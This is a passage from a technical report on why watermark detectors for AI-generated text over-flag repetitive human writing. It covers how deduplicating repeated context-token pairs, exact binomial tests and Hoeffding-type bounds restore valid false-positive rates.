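No practical context width prevents long runs of a single token from producing repeated pairs of context and token. A row of 41 newlines contains 40 identical pairs with *h* = 1 and still 37 with *h* = 4. The text with the p-value of 10⁻²¹ had a context width of 2, and the original paper recommends 2 to 3.

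Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use no context at all (*h* = 0). Their watermark has one green list for the whole text, which makes it more robust to edits but also makes every recurrence of a word a repeat. If "the" occurs 15 times in a text, all 15 have the same colour, whatever comes before them. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the z-score of an unwatermarked text that grows with Σ*m*ⱼ²/*T* and with the largest single *m*ⱼ. In their experiments on 200-token texts, they suggest a threshold of 6 instead of 4.

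### Different words, same green list

When the context is several tokens long, the program has to combine them into one seed, and some ways of doing so discard most of the context. The second Maryland paper compares three methods. Each token has a number *x* in the vocabulary, *s* is a secret number, and *P* is a function that scrambles one whole number into another. The token just before the current one has the number *x*₁, and the one furthest back in the context has the number *x*ₕ.

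| Hash | Seed | Contexts that share a green list |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | *P*(*s* · (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₕ)) | Those whose token numbers have the same sum |
| Skip | *P*(*s* · *x*ₕ) | Those with the same token *h* places back |
| Minimum | the smallest of *P*(*s* · *x*₁), …, *P*(*s* · *x*ₕ) | Those in which the same token gives the smallest value |

The additive hash ignores word order. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same sum, so a full stop after either one has the same colour. Unrelated contexts can also have the same sum, because for *h* = 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 6 × 10¹⁸ possible contexts but only about 200,000 possible sums. However, such a collision affects the variance only if the next token is also the same, and two particular contexts rarely have the same sum unless they contain the same words.

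The minimum hash is a bigger concern. It gives every token in the window a pseudorandom value, and the token with the smallest value alone determines the green list. For example, if each word is one token and *h* = 4, the windows before "man" in "but the tired old man" and "met by the same man" share only the word "the". There is a 1 in 7 chance that "the" has the smallest value of the seven different words in these windows. If it does, both windows produce the same green list, and "man" has the same colour in both places. A detector that skips repeated five-token sequences would still count both occurrences, because the sequences differ.

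How often this happens depends on the key. Under an unlucky key, a very common token has one of the smallest values and determines the list for the next four positions nearly every time it occurs. If one token in twenty is "the", and "the" has such a value, about a fifth of the text uses a single green list, and any word that recurs in those positions has the same colour each time.

SelfHash, the scheme that the group's code instructions recommend with *h* = 4, combines the minimum hash with the candidate token. It multiplies the smallest value in the window by *P*(*k*), where *k* is the candidate's number, and uses the product as the seed. Each candidate after a given context therefore has its own seed. SelfHash doesn't reduce collisions between contexts, because a token's colour still depends on only two tokens, the candidate and one of the four before it.

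For a vocabulary of 50,000, that allows 2.5 billion combinations, as many as the simple LeftHash scheme with *h* = 1. A hash that kept all the information in a four-token context would allow about 3 × 10²³. Consistent with this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that SelfHash with a width of 4 produced watermarked text about as repetitive as LeftHash with a width of 1. They accepted the narrower dependence for robustness, because editing one token in the window changes the seed only if the old token had the smallest value or the new one does.

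## False-positive rates measured on human text, and two corrections

Calculations like the one for the list of forty names give the chance of a false positive for a single text. The overall rate also depends on how many human texts are that repetitive, which no formula gives. Measuring the overall rate requires running the detector on a large amount of human writing and counting the false positives.

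### A million tests on Wikipedia

Fernandez and colleagues measured false-positive rates on human text in 2023. They took 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages, split them into tokens with Meta's LLaMA tokenizer, and used 256 tokens from each. They tested every text with ten different keys, for a million tests per context width, all with γ = 0.25. None of the texts carried the watermark, so every flag was a false positive.

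If p-values are correct, 1% of unwatermarked texts should have a p-value below 0.01, 0.1% should have one below 0.001, and so on. The z-test failed this check. The 2023 paper plots the measured false-positive rates without listing the numbers, but describes them as "much higher" than the theoretical ones. A later account of the experiment, in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), adds a plot of the p-values themselves, which are not spread evenly between 0 and 1 as they should be.

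A million tests are enough to check the advertised rate of 3 in 100,000. If it were correct, about 32 tests would score above 4, give or take 6, so even a doubling would stand out. (The uncertainty is really somewhat larger, because each text appears ten times, once per key.)

The false-positive rates came closer to their theoretical values as the context width increased. But Fernandez and colleagues judged that reliable p-values would need a width far above 8, and every added token of context makes the watermark easier to destroy by editing. They therefore kept the watermark unchanged and made two corrections to the detector.

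### Exact probabilities

The first correction replaced the normal curve with the exact binomial distribution, but this could fix only part of the problem. With 256 tokens, γ = 0.25 and independent colours, the exact chance of a score above 4 is 6.5 in 100,000, about twice the nominal rate. At a threshold of 4.75, where the normal curve gives 1 in a million, the exact chance is 3.5 in a million. In this range, the normal approximation therefore explains false-positive rates of two to four times the nominal rate, and any larger excess must have another cause.

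Fernandez and colleagues found that the exact test narrowed the gap between theoretical and measured false-positive rates, especially at low rates. They still found too many false positives, because the exact test did not correct for repeated phrases.

### Counting each pair once

The second step was deduplication. The detector works through the text as follows:

1. It starts with an empty record.
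2. At each position, it takes the token together with the *h* tokens before it.
3. If this sequence is already on the record, it skips the token. Otherwise it adds the sequence to the record and checks the token's colour.
4. At the end, it computes the p-value from the number of green tokens among those it checked. *T* is now the number of tokens checked, not the length of the text.

The detector can keep any copy of a repeated context-token pair, since all copies have the same colour. It is easy to forget to remove the repeats from the length *T* as well as from the green count. A program that makes this mistake will produce scores that are too low and miss watermarked texts.

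Fernandez and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which the detector skips a token whenever its context has occurred before, even if the token itself is different. In the list of forty names, if no name shares a token with another, skipping repeated pairs leaves 161 of the 200 scored tokens. Skipping repeated contexts leaves only 121, because it also skips the first token of nearly every name.

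The stricter rule, which scores each context only once, also discards new tokens that follow a repeated context. These tokens are good evidence because their colours are nearly independent, and discarding them barely lowers the false-positive rate. Fernandez and colleagues chose to skip only repeated pairs of context and token because this keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked texts. Skipping repeated pairs also works for *h* = 0, where the context is always empty and the stricter rule would score only one token.

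Kirchenbauer and colleagues had proposed the same rule without measuring its effect. When Fernandez and colleagues combined it with the exact test, the measured rates matched the theoretical ones for every context width except zero. If the detector flags p-values below the nominal rate, the two corrections together reduce the chance of a false positive on the list of names with γ = 0.25 from 21% to at most about 3 in 100,000.

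At *h* = 0 the measured rate was still slightly too high. The paper doesn't explain why. Repeats can't be the reason, because the detector scores each word of the vocabulary at most once per text, so the rate averaged over all possible keys should be no higher than the nominal one. The most likely explanation is the small number of keys. With *h* = 0, each key has a single green list that determines whether "the" and "of" are green in every text, so ten keys give only ten draws for the most common words.

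Fernandez and colleagues write that their tests control the false-positive rate even below 1 in a million, but a million trials are too few to establish that. Even if none had produced a false positive, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be 3 in a million.

The result also doesn't carry over to SelfHash, where different contexts can share a seed, because the watermark in their paper computes the seed from the whole context with a cryptographic hash function. With SelfHash, it would be safer to skip a token if the same token has already occurred with the same seed.

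### Why the original authors saw a smaller problem

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran their own check in an appendix to their second paper and described the problem in much milder terms. Using LeftHash with *h* = 1 and counting every repeat, they found a false-positive rate "slightly higher" than the p-values implied. When they counted each pair only once, the difference disappeared.

The same appendix contains measurements of the threshold needed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which was near 4 for short texts. With deduplication, the threshold fell towards 3.09 for longer texts, as theory predicts, but without deduplication it stayed above 3.09 even for the longest texts.

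This neatly separates the two errors, since the one from the normal approximation fades as a text grows and the one from repetition doesn't.

The two groups agree on the cause and the fix. They describe the size of the problem differently partly because they used different texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used C4, a collection of English web pages that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark, which removes most headings and list items. The other group used Wikipedia, which has many lists and many short articles built from a template, like the one on *Nesothrips*. The range of languages probably added to the repetition. LLaMA's tokenizer has only 32,000 tokens and encodes characters outside its vocabulary as individual bytes, so text in some scripts consists largely of a few byte tokens in varying order.

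The number of texts also differed. If the Maryland group used its usual sample of about 500 unwatermarked texts, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 depended on the one or two highest-scoring texts.

But the most important difference is probably how far into the tail each group measured. Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is like the list of forty names, and the other 999 contain no repetition. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the lists produce 21 false positives per 100,000 texts at *z* > 4, and the other texts produce 6. The total is more than eight times the nominal rate.

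At *z* > 2, the same lists would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the nominal rate of 2.28%, even if every one of them scored above 2. A sample of 500 texts would probably contain no such list. So both groups can be right when one reports a slight excess and the other a large one.

### Five corpora in 2026

A recent experiment on a related watermark shows the same pattern in real documents. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a watermark that marks the bytes in which a computer stores a text, instead of the tokens, so one detector can check the output of models with different tokenizers. The key and up to eight preceding bytes determine a pseudorandom score between 0 and 1 for each possible next byte. The model favours tokens whose bytes have high scores, and the detector tests whether the average score in a text is above one half.

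This scheme uses continuous scores, whereas the green-list watermark has only two colours, so the exact rates don't carry over. But a byte that follows the same context always gets the same score, so repeated phrases cause the same problem.

Wang and Li ran the detector on human documents from five collections: C4, Wikipedia, answers to questions on Reddit (LFQA), and the Chinese and German parts of mC4, a multilingual counterpart of C4. They took 1,000 documents from each of the first three and 1,500 from each mC4 part, cut each document to 400 characters, and tested it with five keys. The table gives the share of tests above two thresholds, first counting every repeat of a context-byte pair and then counting each pair once.

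| Collection | *z* > 2, all repeats | *z* > 2, deduplicated | *z* > 3, all repeats | *z* > 3, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Wikipedia | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| LFQA | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| mC4, Chinese | 5.1% | 1.9% | 1.31% | 0.08% |
| mC4, German | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| Nominal rate | 2.28% | 2.28% | 0.135% | 0.135% |

For Chinese text with all repeats counted, the false-positive rate is about twice the nominal rate at *z* > 2, nearly ten times at *z* > 3, and 150 times at *z* > 4, where it is 0.48%. The problem would look moderate if measured only at *z* > 2.

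The Chinese scores have a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1. A normal curve that wide would put about 0.13% of documents above 4, but the actual share is more than three times as large, so a minority of the documents must be far more repetitive than the rest.

The Chinese rates may be high partly because a common Chinese character takes three bytes. A context of eight bytes covers fewer than three such characters, compared with eight letters or spaces in English, so even a short recurring phrase produces identical pairs.

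The Wikipedia results look harmless by comparison. They may not contradict the 2023 experiment, though, because 400 characters of English are only about 100 tokens, and the excerpts are mostly ordinary prose if they come from the start of each article. Wang and Li also had only 5,000 tests for this collection, too few to conclude much about scores above 4.

With deduplication, the false-positive rate at *z* > 2 is between 1.9% and 2.4% for all five collections. No document scored above 4 with any key in 30,000 tests, where we would expect about one false positive at the advertised rate of 3 in 100,000. If the tests were independent, this result would put the true rate below 10 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, which is compatible with the advertised rate but doesn't confirm it.

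### A million more passages

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports a larger check on a watermark from another family, called Gumbel-max. This kind of watermark leaves the logits unchanged. The key and the context assign a pseudorandom number to every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token by combining these numbers with the model's probabilities. As with the green list, a repeated context-token pair always has the same score. Fernandez, who also co-wrote *TextSeal*, had run the 2023 Wikipedia experiment on both kinds of watermark, and the same two kinds of correction had worked for both.

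The *TextSeal* detector uses a context of three tokens and scores each distinct context-token pair once. Sander and colleagues ran it on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. The measured false-positive rate didn't exceed the nominal rate and followed it closely down to about 1 in 10,000.

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a million passages should produce about 100 false positives, so the measurement is fairly precise. It is good evidence that deduplication works on ordinary encyclopedia text when the context is a few tokens wide. However, the lowest rate tested is still three times the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed, and the test used a different watermark.

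### Problems that deduplication doesn't solve

Deduplication removes the dependence between copies of the same pair, but colours can depend on each other in other ways. For example, *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. The watermark divides the vocabulary into three colours and makes the model favour certain combinations of colours in tokens two places apart. Words with similar meanings tend to have the same colour, so that the mark can survive when someone swaps in a synonym.

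A threshold of *z* > 4 flagged none of 500 human texts with one model's colouring, but three of 300 (1%) with another's. Random strings of tokens produced no false positives with the second colouring, so the cause has to be something in natural language. Arabi and colleagues think it is the correlation between the colours of neighbouring words. They advise setting the threshold separately for each model, using that model's unwatermarked text.

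The green list should be largely free of this problem, because its hash doesn't depend on what words mean. But the example is a reason to test a new watermark on human text even if its detector skips every repeat.

Deduplication also can't help with phrases that come from outside the text. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Fernandez tested whether a company can tell that someone has trained a model on its watermarked output. The company gives the suspect model watermarked prompts and scores a very large number of tokens from its answers. As a control, Fernandez ran the same procedure on models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

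The average p-value in the control should have been 0.5, but it was below 10⁻³⁰ with a detector that scored each distinct pair once. The answers evidently repeated phrases from the prompts, which gave them extra green pairs. After Fernandez made the detector ignore every context that also occurred in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

This experiment used machine-written text and watermarked prompts, so its results don't contradict the rates measured on Wikipedia. But a person who reuses some of the wording of a watermarked message when answering it could pick up green pairs in the same way.

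### What deduplication costs

A detector that skips tokens has less evidence. Fernandez and colleagues measured how many tokens remain to be scored in watermarked answers from Guanaco-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, using 1,000 prompts with ten answers each. The detector scored about 150 tokens per answer for context widths *h* of 1 and 4, but only about 100 for *h* = 0, where it skips every repeat of a common word.

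If the share of green tokens stays the same, cutting the token count from 150 to 100 lowers an expected score of 5 to about 4.1. The next table gives the corrected test's detection rates at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Bias δ | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | 58% | 77% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 88% | 88% |

These rates are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for δ = 2 in their first paper. Deduplication is probably not the main reason. The chat answers were shorter than the 200-token news passages in the original experiment, and answers to instructions tend to be more predictable than open-ended continuations. The threshold was also stricter, and γ was 0.25 instead of 0.5. Fernandez and colleagues don't give detection rates for the same answers with all repeats counted, so their experiment can't isolate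 the effect of deduplication.

For ordinary prose and a context of at least one token, skipping repeated sequences probably excludes few tokens. The detector scored about as many tokens per answer with a one-token context (*h* = 1) as with a four-token context (*h* = 4), where almost no sequences repeat.

Deduplication can also improve detection in repetitive text. The watermarked list of forty names, with γ = 0.5, scores only about 4.0 if the newline pair is red and the detector counts every repeat. If the detector counts each pair once, the list scores about 7.5 whether the newline pair is red or green, and the detector will almost always find the watermark.

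There is therefore little reason to count repeats, and the *ByteMark* and *TextSeal* detectors both skip them. But users can turn deduplication off in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' published code, and the z-score doesn't show whether they did. Anyone who relies on a score of 4 as evidence against a writer needs to check whether repeats were counted, particularly if the text is a list, a table or a page of Chinese.

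## What can be proved about false positives

Measurements on Wikipedia or C4 show how often a detector flags the texts tested. A proof can cover every text, including poems, forms and languages that nobody has measured, because the probability is calculated over random choices of the key rather than over a distribution of texts.

Zhao and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the probability that the detector flags a fixed text when the key is drawn at random and the text doesn't depend on it. Their definition allows this rate to differ between texts, which is necessary when the detector counts repeats. With deduplication, a single upper limit on the rate holds for all texts.

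### A guarantee for every text

The guarantee needs three conditions:

- The text doesn't depend on the key. Its writer neither knew the key nor copied from text marked with it.
- The key is random, and the hash gives each new context its own random green list, independent of all the others.
- The detector scores each distinct context-token pair once.

The chance that the text scores *z* or more is then at most

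exp(−2γ(1−γ)*z*²)

The formula does not depend on the writer's vocabulary, style or language, or on the length of the text. It applies to one test of one text. Using the same key for many texts, or testing a text repeatedly as it grows, requires further arguments.

### The proof

A fixed text has a fixed list of *n* distinct pairs, and only their colours are random. Suppose *m*_c different tokens follow context *c* in the text, and *Y*_c of them are green. Over all contexts, the *m*_c sum to *n* and the *Y*_c to the green count *G*.

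Different contexts have separate green lists, so the *Y*_c are independent. Tokens that follow the same context share a list of fixed size, so their colours behave like draws without replacement. In the toy vocabulary of four animal names, two of them green, the chance that "dog" and "cat" are both green is 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 4 if their colours were independent. The difference is tiny for a real vocabulary, but drawing without replacement always keeps the count closer to its average than independent colours would.

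The statistician Wassily Hoeffding made this precise in 1963. He proved that if *f* is a convex function, the average of *f*(count) is never higher for draws without replacement than for draws with replacement. The exponential function is convex, so for any λ > 0

E[exp(λ(*G* − γ*n*))] = Π_c E[exp(λ(*Y*_c − γ*m*_c))] ≤ (E[exp(λ(*X* − γ))])ⁿ

where E stands for the average over random keys and *X* is the colour of a single pair, 1 with probability γ and otherwise 0. The equality holds because the contexts are independent, and the inequality is Hoeffding's comparison. Another result from the same paper says that each factor on the right is at most exp(λ²/8), because *X* lies between 0 and 1.

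The last ingredient is Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity reaches *a* times its average with probability at most 1/*a*. Applied to the exponential above, it gives

P(*G* − γ*n* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−λ*t* + *n*λ²/8)

This is true for every positive λ, so we can choose λ = 4*t*/*n*, which minimizes the right side. The bound becomes exp(−2*t*²/*n*). A score of *z* corresponds to a surplus of *t* = *z*√(*n*γ(1−γ)) green tokens, and substituting this for *t* gives the formula above.

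### What the bound guarantees

For γ = 0.5 and *z* = 4, the bound is exp(−8), or 3.4 in 10,000, about ten times the advertised rate of 3 in 100,000. Guaranteeing the advertised rate with this formula requires raising the threshold to about 4.55. For a text with 200 distinct pairs, this increases the number of green tokens needed only slightly, from 129 to 133.

The formula gives much weaker guarantees for smaller green fractions. At *z* = 4, it guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 0.25% for γ = 0.25 and 5.6% for γ = 0.1. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 3 in 100,000 requires raising the *z* threshold to 5.26 and 7.59, respectively. The guarantees weaken because exp(−2*t*²/*n*) doesn't contain γ. The proof uses only the fact that each colour counts as 0 or 1, not how rare green is.

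The true false-positive rate can be far below a proven bound. Another theorem of Hoeffding's, from 1956, gives a much lower bound. It applies to *n* independent yes-or-no draws whose probabilities may differ. For a given expected total, the chance of a total at least one above the expected value is highest when all the probabilities are equal (the binomial case). The theorem also covers draws without replacement, because the number of green tokens after one context has the same distribution as a sum of independent draws with unequal probabilities.

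Fernandez and colleagues computed an exact binomial p-value after deduplication. Under the three conditions, this p-value is therefore a proven upper limit on the false-positive probability whenever the green-token count is at least one above the expected number.

For 200 distinct pairs, γ = 0.5 and a score above 4, this limit is 2.5 in 100,000. The rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed is therefore proved in this case, as long as the detector removes repeats and the key is random. At γ = 0.25, the detector must require one or two more green tokens than a score above 4 does to reach about the same rate.

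### Can a real hash count as random?

No real hash satisfies the second condition exactly. A generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can produce at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ different green lists, a tiny fraction of the ways to split a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

A keyed function such as AES can stand in for a truly random function. Such functions are designed so that, without the key, no feasible computation can tell their output from a random function's. Running the detector on a fixed text is a feasible computation, so if some text had a noticeably higher false-positive rate under AES than under a truly random function, running the detector on it would tell the two apart and so break AES. The guarantee therefore carries over, apart from a negligible error, as long as the keyed function is secure.

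This argument requires the hash to keep the whole context. The minimum hash in the second Maryland paper does not, so with that hash the proof works only if the detector scores each combination of seed and token once.

### If the detector counts every repeat

Without deduplication, a pair that occurs *m*ⱼ times adds either 0 or *m*ⱼ to the green count. The same argument still applies, but each pair now has a range of *m*ⱼ instead of 1, and the bound becomes

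P(*G* − γ*T* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*t*²/Σⱼ *m*ⱼ²)

where *T* is again the number of scored tokens, repeats included. For a 100-token passage that someone pastes twice, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the bound is 1.8%. The true rate is 0.18%.

For the list of forty names, Σ*m*ⱼ² is 1,760, and the bound on the chance of 129 or more green tokens is 38%. The true chance is 4.5%, so the bound is valid but too loose to be much use. To guarantee a rate of 3 in 100,000 for this list, the threshold would have to be 196 green tokens out of 200. A watermarked list would have perhaps 160, so the detector would miss it. After deduplication the list has 161 pairs, and a threshold of 110 green pairs gives the same guarantee.

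Zhao and colleagues give an extreme case in which a user asks for the word "Goal" a hundred thousand times. Depending on the key, the tokens are either all green or all red. With γ = 0.5, half of all keys give this text a score of 316, so no proof can give a useful limit on false positives for a detector that counts every repeat. With deduplication, the detector counts only one token, and the score can't exceed 1.

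### One green list for every context

For their own watermark, which has a single green list (*h* = 0), Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the score that depends on two measures of repetition. If token *i* occurs *c*ᵢ times in a text of *n* tokens, *V* is Σ*c*ᵢ²/*n* and *C* is the count of the most frequent token. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of green list,

*z* ≤ √(64*V* ln(9/α)/(1−γ)) + 16*C* ln(9/α)/√(*n*γ(1−γ))

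Since *V* and *C* depend only on the text, a detector could compute the right-hand side for each text and use it as the threshold. Repetitive texts would get higher thresholds than varied ones, and the false-positive rate would be at most α for both. Zhao and colleagues add that their arguments about false positives also apply to watermarks with wider contexts.

The formula's constants are so large that the threshold can exceed the highest possible score. Take a text of 200 tokens in which "the" occurs 12 times, the comma 10 times, the full stop 8 times, "of" and "and" 6 times each, "to" 5 times and every other token once, so that *V* is 2.79. For γ = 0.5 and α = 3 in 100,000, the formula gives a threshold of more than 400, but a text of 200 tokens scores only 14 even if every token is green.

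With these values of γ and α, the second term alone exceeds the highest possible score whenever one token makes up more than 0.25% of the text, however long the text is, and "the" makes up around 5% of ordinary English. No detector could therefore use the theorem as it stands, though it does show how the threshold should depend on repetition.

The large constants come from the inequality that the proof relies on, which covers random permutations in general. The Hoeffding bound for repeated pairs gives a much lower threshold for the same watermark:

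*z* = √(*V* ln(1/α)/(2γ(1−γ)))

For γ = 0.5 and α = 3 in 100,000, this threshold is about 4.55√*V*, or 7.6 for the example text. Zhao and colleagues suggest a threshold of 6, at which the Hoeffding bound for the example text is 1.6 in 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a detector that scores each distinct token once, which makes *V* and *C* both equal to 1. The first term of their formula is still 40, so the detector cannot flag a text with fewer than about 1,600 different tokens. In practice they use a threshold from the normal curve, with a small correction for the fixed size of the green list, but they had no proof that this threshold holds at any particular length. A threshold based on the exact binomial p-value does have such a proof, because Hoeffding's 1956 theorem applies even if all the tokens share a single context.

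### DiPmark's alternative to the z-test

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a different way to get a guaranteed rate. Their watermark, DiPmark, also favours green tokens, but it adjusts the probabilities so that each token keeps its original chance on average over random keys. They reject the z-test because the normal approximation is imprecise, and replace it with a bound. In this report's notation, where γ is the green fraction, the chance that a share *q* or more of *n* tokens is green is at most

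exp(−*n* · KL(*q*‖γ)), with KL(*q*‖γ) = *q* ln(*q*/γ) + (1−*q*) ln((1−*q*)/(1−γ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof is the same as the one above, except that it uses the exact average of the exponential instead of the looser bound exp(λ²/8), so γ appears in the formula again.

The table compares the two bounds with the exact binomial probability. Each row uses 200 distinct pairs and the smallest green count that scores above 4. The last three columns give false positives per 100,000 texts.

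| γ | Green tokens | Hoeffding bound | DiPmark bound | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 22 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 193 | 49 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 5,558 | 137 | 18.6 |

The DiPmark bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's for small γ but still seven or eight times the binomial value. Since all three columns give valid upper bounds for deduplicated text, a detector may as well use the lowest.

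Wu and colleagues treat their bound as though it were the p-value. In their example, 57 of 100 tokens are green and γ = 0.5, so the exact p-value is 0.097. The z-test gives 0.08 and their bound gives 0.37. They conclude that the z-test would wrongly flag the text at a 10% false-positive rate, but an exact test at that level would flag it too.

DiPmark's theorem also assumes that token colours are independent, so its false-positive guarantee is unreliable for repetitive text. DiPmark's generator records the contexts it has used and leaves a token unmarked when its context recurs, but the detector scores every token, including those with repeated contexts.

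The looseness of the bound partly hides this problem. Wu and colleagues tested 500 unwatermarked texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The z-test flagged 12 texts, and their own test flagged 4, which is below the nominal rate. But if the colours were independent, their test would flag only about one text in 1,000, so they should have seen one false positive at most. Repeated phrases probably caused the excess in both tests.

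### When the normal curve is justified

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* contains a theorem that supports the z-test. The paper is about recognising copies of a model. A company trains its model to write watermarked text on one subject or in one language, such as French, and later questions a suspect model and tests the answers for the watermark. It joins the answers to as many as 1,000 questions into one long text, and the normal approximation behind the z-test is most accurate for long texts.

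According to the theorem, the z-score of a deduplicated text approaches a standard normal distribution as the text grows, if the standard deviation used to compute it includes the correction for the fixed list size and no single context dominates. The second condition means that the largest *m*_c, the number of different tokens after a single context, must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of pairs (after a small adjustment for the fixed list size). The proof treats each context as an independent block. A version of the central limit theorem applies if no block is large compared with the standard deviation of the total.

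The paper argues that natural text is likely to meet this condition. I am less sure for *h* = 1, because the number of different words that follow "the" may well grow faster than a square root. For *h* = 0 the condition always fails, because all the tokens share one context.

The condition is stricter than necessary. The green count for each context behaves like a sum of independent draws, so the total does too. Such a sum approaches the normal curve whenever its variance grows without limit, regardless of how the tokens are spread over contexts.

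The theorem describes only what happens as the text grows. It doesn't give the size of the error for a text of 200 tokens, so it can't support a false-positive rate such as 3 in 100,000 at that length.

### What repeats are worth

Discarding repeats makes the false-positive rate provable, but it might throw away evidence. An alternative is to keep the repeats and correct the threshold. Cai and colleagues point out that one can tell from a text exactly which positions share random values, so a program can simulate how an unwatermarked text with the same repeats would score. For the green-list watermark, the program would colour each distinct pair at random, add up the score with all copies included, and do this many times to set the threshold. The threshold for the list of forty names would be very high but correct.

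The choice between keeping and discarding repeats then depends on which method detects more watermarked texts. Cai and colleagues study this for two other watermarks, Gumbel-max and inverse-transform. They group positions with the same context into blocks, and positions that also have the same next token into sub-blocks. The 200 positions in the list of forty names form 121 blocks and 161 sub-blocks.

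The next step is to find the "minimal units", the smallest groups that are independent of each other. For Gumbel-max, these are the sub-blocks, because each vocabulary token has its own random number even when the context is the same.

For the inverse-transform watermark, the independent units are whole blocks of tokens that follow the same context, because the detector scores every token in a block against the same random number *U*. Both *U* and the token's random position lie between 0 and 1, and the detector counts a short distance between them as evidence of the watermark. If *U* is 0.5, no token can be more than 0.5 away, so the tokens in that block look, on average, slightly more watermarked than they should.

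A detector doesn't know the probabilities from which the model picked its words, so Cai and colleagues judge a scoring rule by its worst case. They assume only that the model never gave any token a probability above 1 − Δ. With the false-positive rate held fixed, they ask how quickly the chance of a missed detection falls as the number of minimal units grows, under the least favourable probabilities that the assumption allows. The best rule is the one for which it falls fastest. Using a close approximation, they reduce this to a separate problem for each unit, which is to find the score function *s* that solves

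min over *s* of max over *P* of { E₀[*s*] + ln E_P[exp(−*s*)] }

E₀ is the average for unwatermarked text, and E_P is the average for watermarked text whose word probabilities are *P*. The first term is large if unwatermarked text scores high, and the second is large if watermarked text scores low.

For Gumbel-max, all copies of a pair share one random number *y* between 0 and 1. The best score for a pair that occurs *k* ≥ 2 times depends on Δ:

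- If Δ is small, so that some words may be almost certain, the best score is ln *y* multiplied by Δ/(1−Δ) and by *k*/(*k*−1). (If *k* exceeds the vocabulary size, the vocabulary size replaces it.)
- If Δ is large, so that the model always has a real choice, the best score is ln(*y*^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + *y*^((1−Δ)/Δ)), which doesn't depend on *k*.
- In a range between the two, no rule is optimal in the sense that Cai and colleagues require, and there is no simple formula.

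Discarding repeats is therefore exactly optimal in the second case, where a pair gets the same score however often it occurs. In the first case, each pair still counts only once, but its weight depends on the number of copies, and a detector that ignores the copies omits only this adjustment. The factor *k*/(*k*−1) is 2 for two copies and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows.

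Discarding identical pairs also does no harm for the inverse-transform watermark, but the best rule must score all the different tokens in a block together. Cai and colleagues prove this only in the limit of a very large vocabulary.

Their theorems don't cover the green-list watermark, but a short calculation limits how much evidence repeated pairs can add there. In an unwatermarked text, a given pair is green with probability γ under a random key, however often it occurs. Finding it green is therefore at most 1/γ times as likely with the watermark as without it, which is a factor of 2 for γ = 0.5 and 4 for γ = 0.25. If the newline pair in the list of names is green, all forty copies together raise the odds that the text is watermarked by at most that factor. The original z-test treats them like forty separate coin tosses that all came up heads, which has a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

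## One secret key applied to many texts

The guarantee for deduplicated text is an average over random keys. For any one text, very few of the possible keys produce a false positive. But a provider draws one key and tests millions of texts with it. The share of texts that this key flags is what matters to the people whose writing is tested.

*AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) uses a deliberately bad detector to show how far the false-positive rate for one key can be from the average over all keys. The detector uses the key to divide the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes, and it flags a text if the last token belongs to the first class. For any given text, one key in a hundred puts the last token in that class, so the average false-positive rate is 1%. But most texts end in a full stop, so the detector flags most texts under about one key in a hundred and very few under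 the rest.

The green-list watermark has a milder form of the same problem. Phrases such as "of the" and "as well as" occur in a large share of English texts, and a given key colours them the same way each time. A key that happens to colour many common phrases green therefore raises the scores of all texts that contain them. Deduplication doesn't prevent this, because it only removes repeats within a single text.

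### A green share of 0.505

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, study a method in which a language model rewrites an existing text and watermarks the new version. They point out that with a fixed key, the average green share of unwatermarked text can differ from γ. For example, it might be 0.505 when γ = 0.5.

In a text of *T* scored tokens, that adds 0.005*T* green tokens on average. The standard deviation is 0.5√*T*, so the average z-score rises from 0 to

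0.005*T* / (0.5√*T*) = 0.01√*T*

The table shows how the shift affects the false-positive rate at *z* > 4, using the normal approximation and assuming the scores keep a standard deviation of 1. Without the shift, the rate is 3.2 in 100,000.

| Tokens scored | Average z-score | False positives per 100,000 | Multiple of the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
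| 10,000 | 1.00 | 135 | 43 |
| 40,000 | 2.00 | 2,275 | 718 |

The shift hardly matters for a short text, because the false-positive rate stays below 6 in 100,000. For a text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, the false-positive rate is 43 times the nominal rate.

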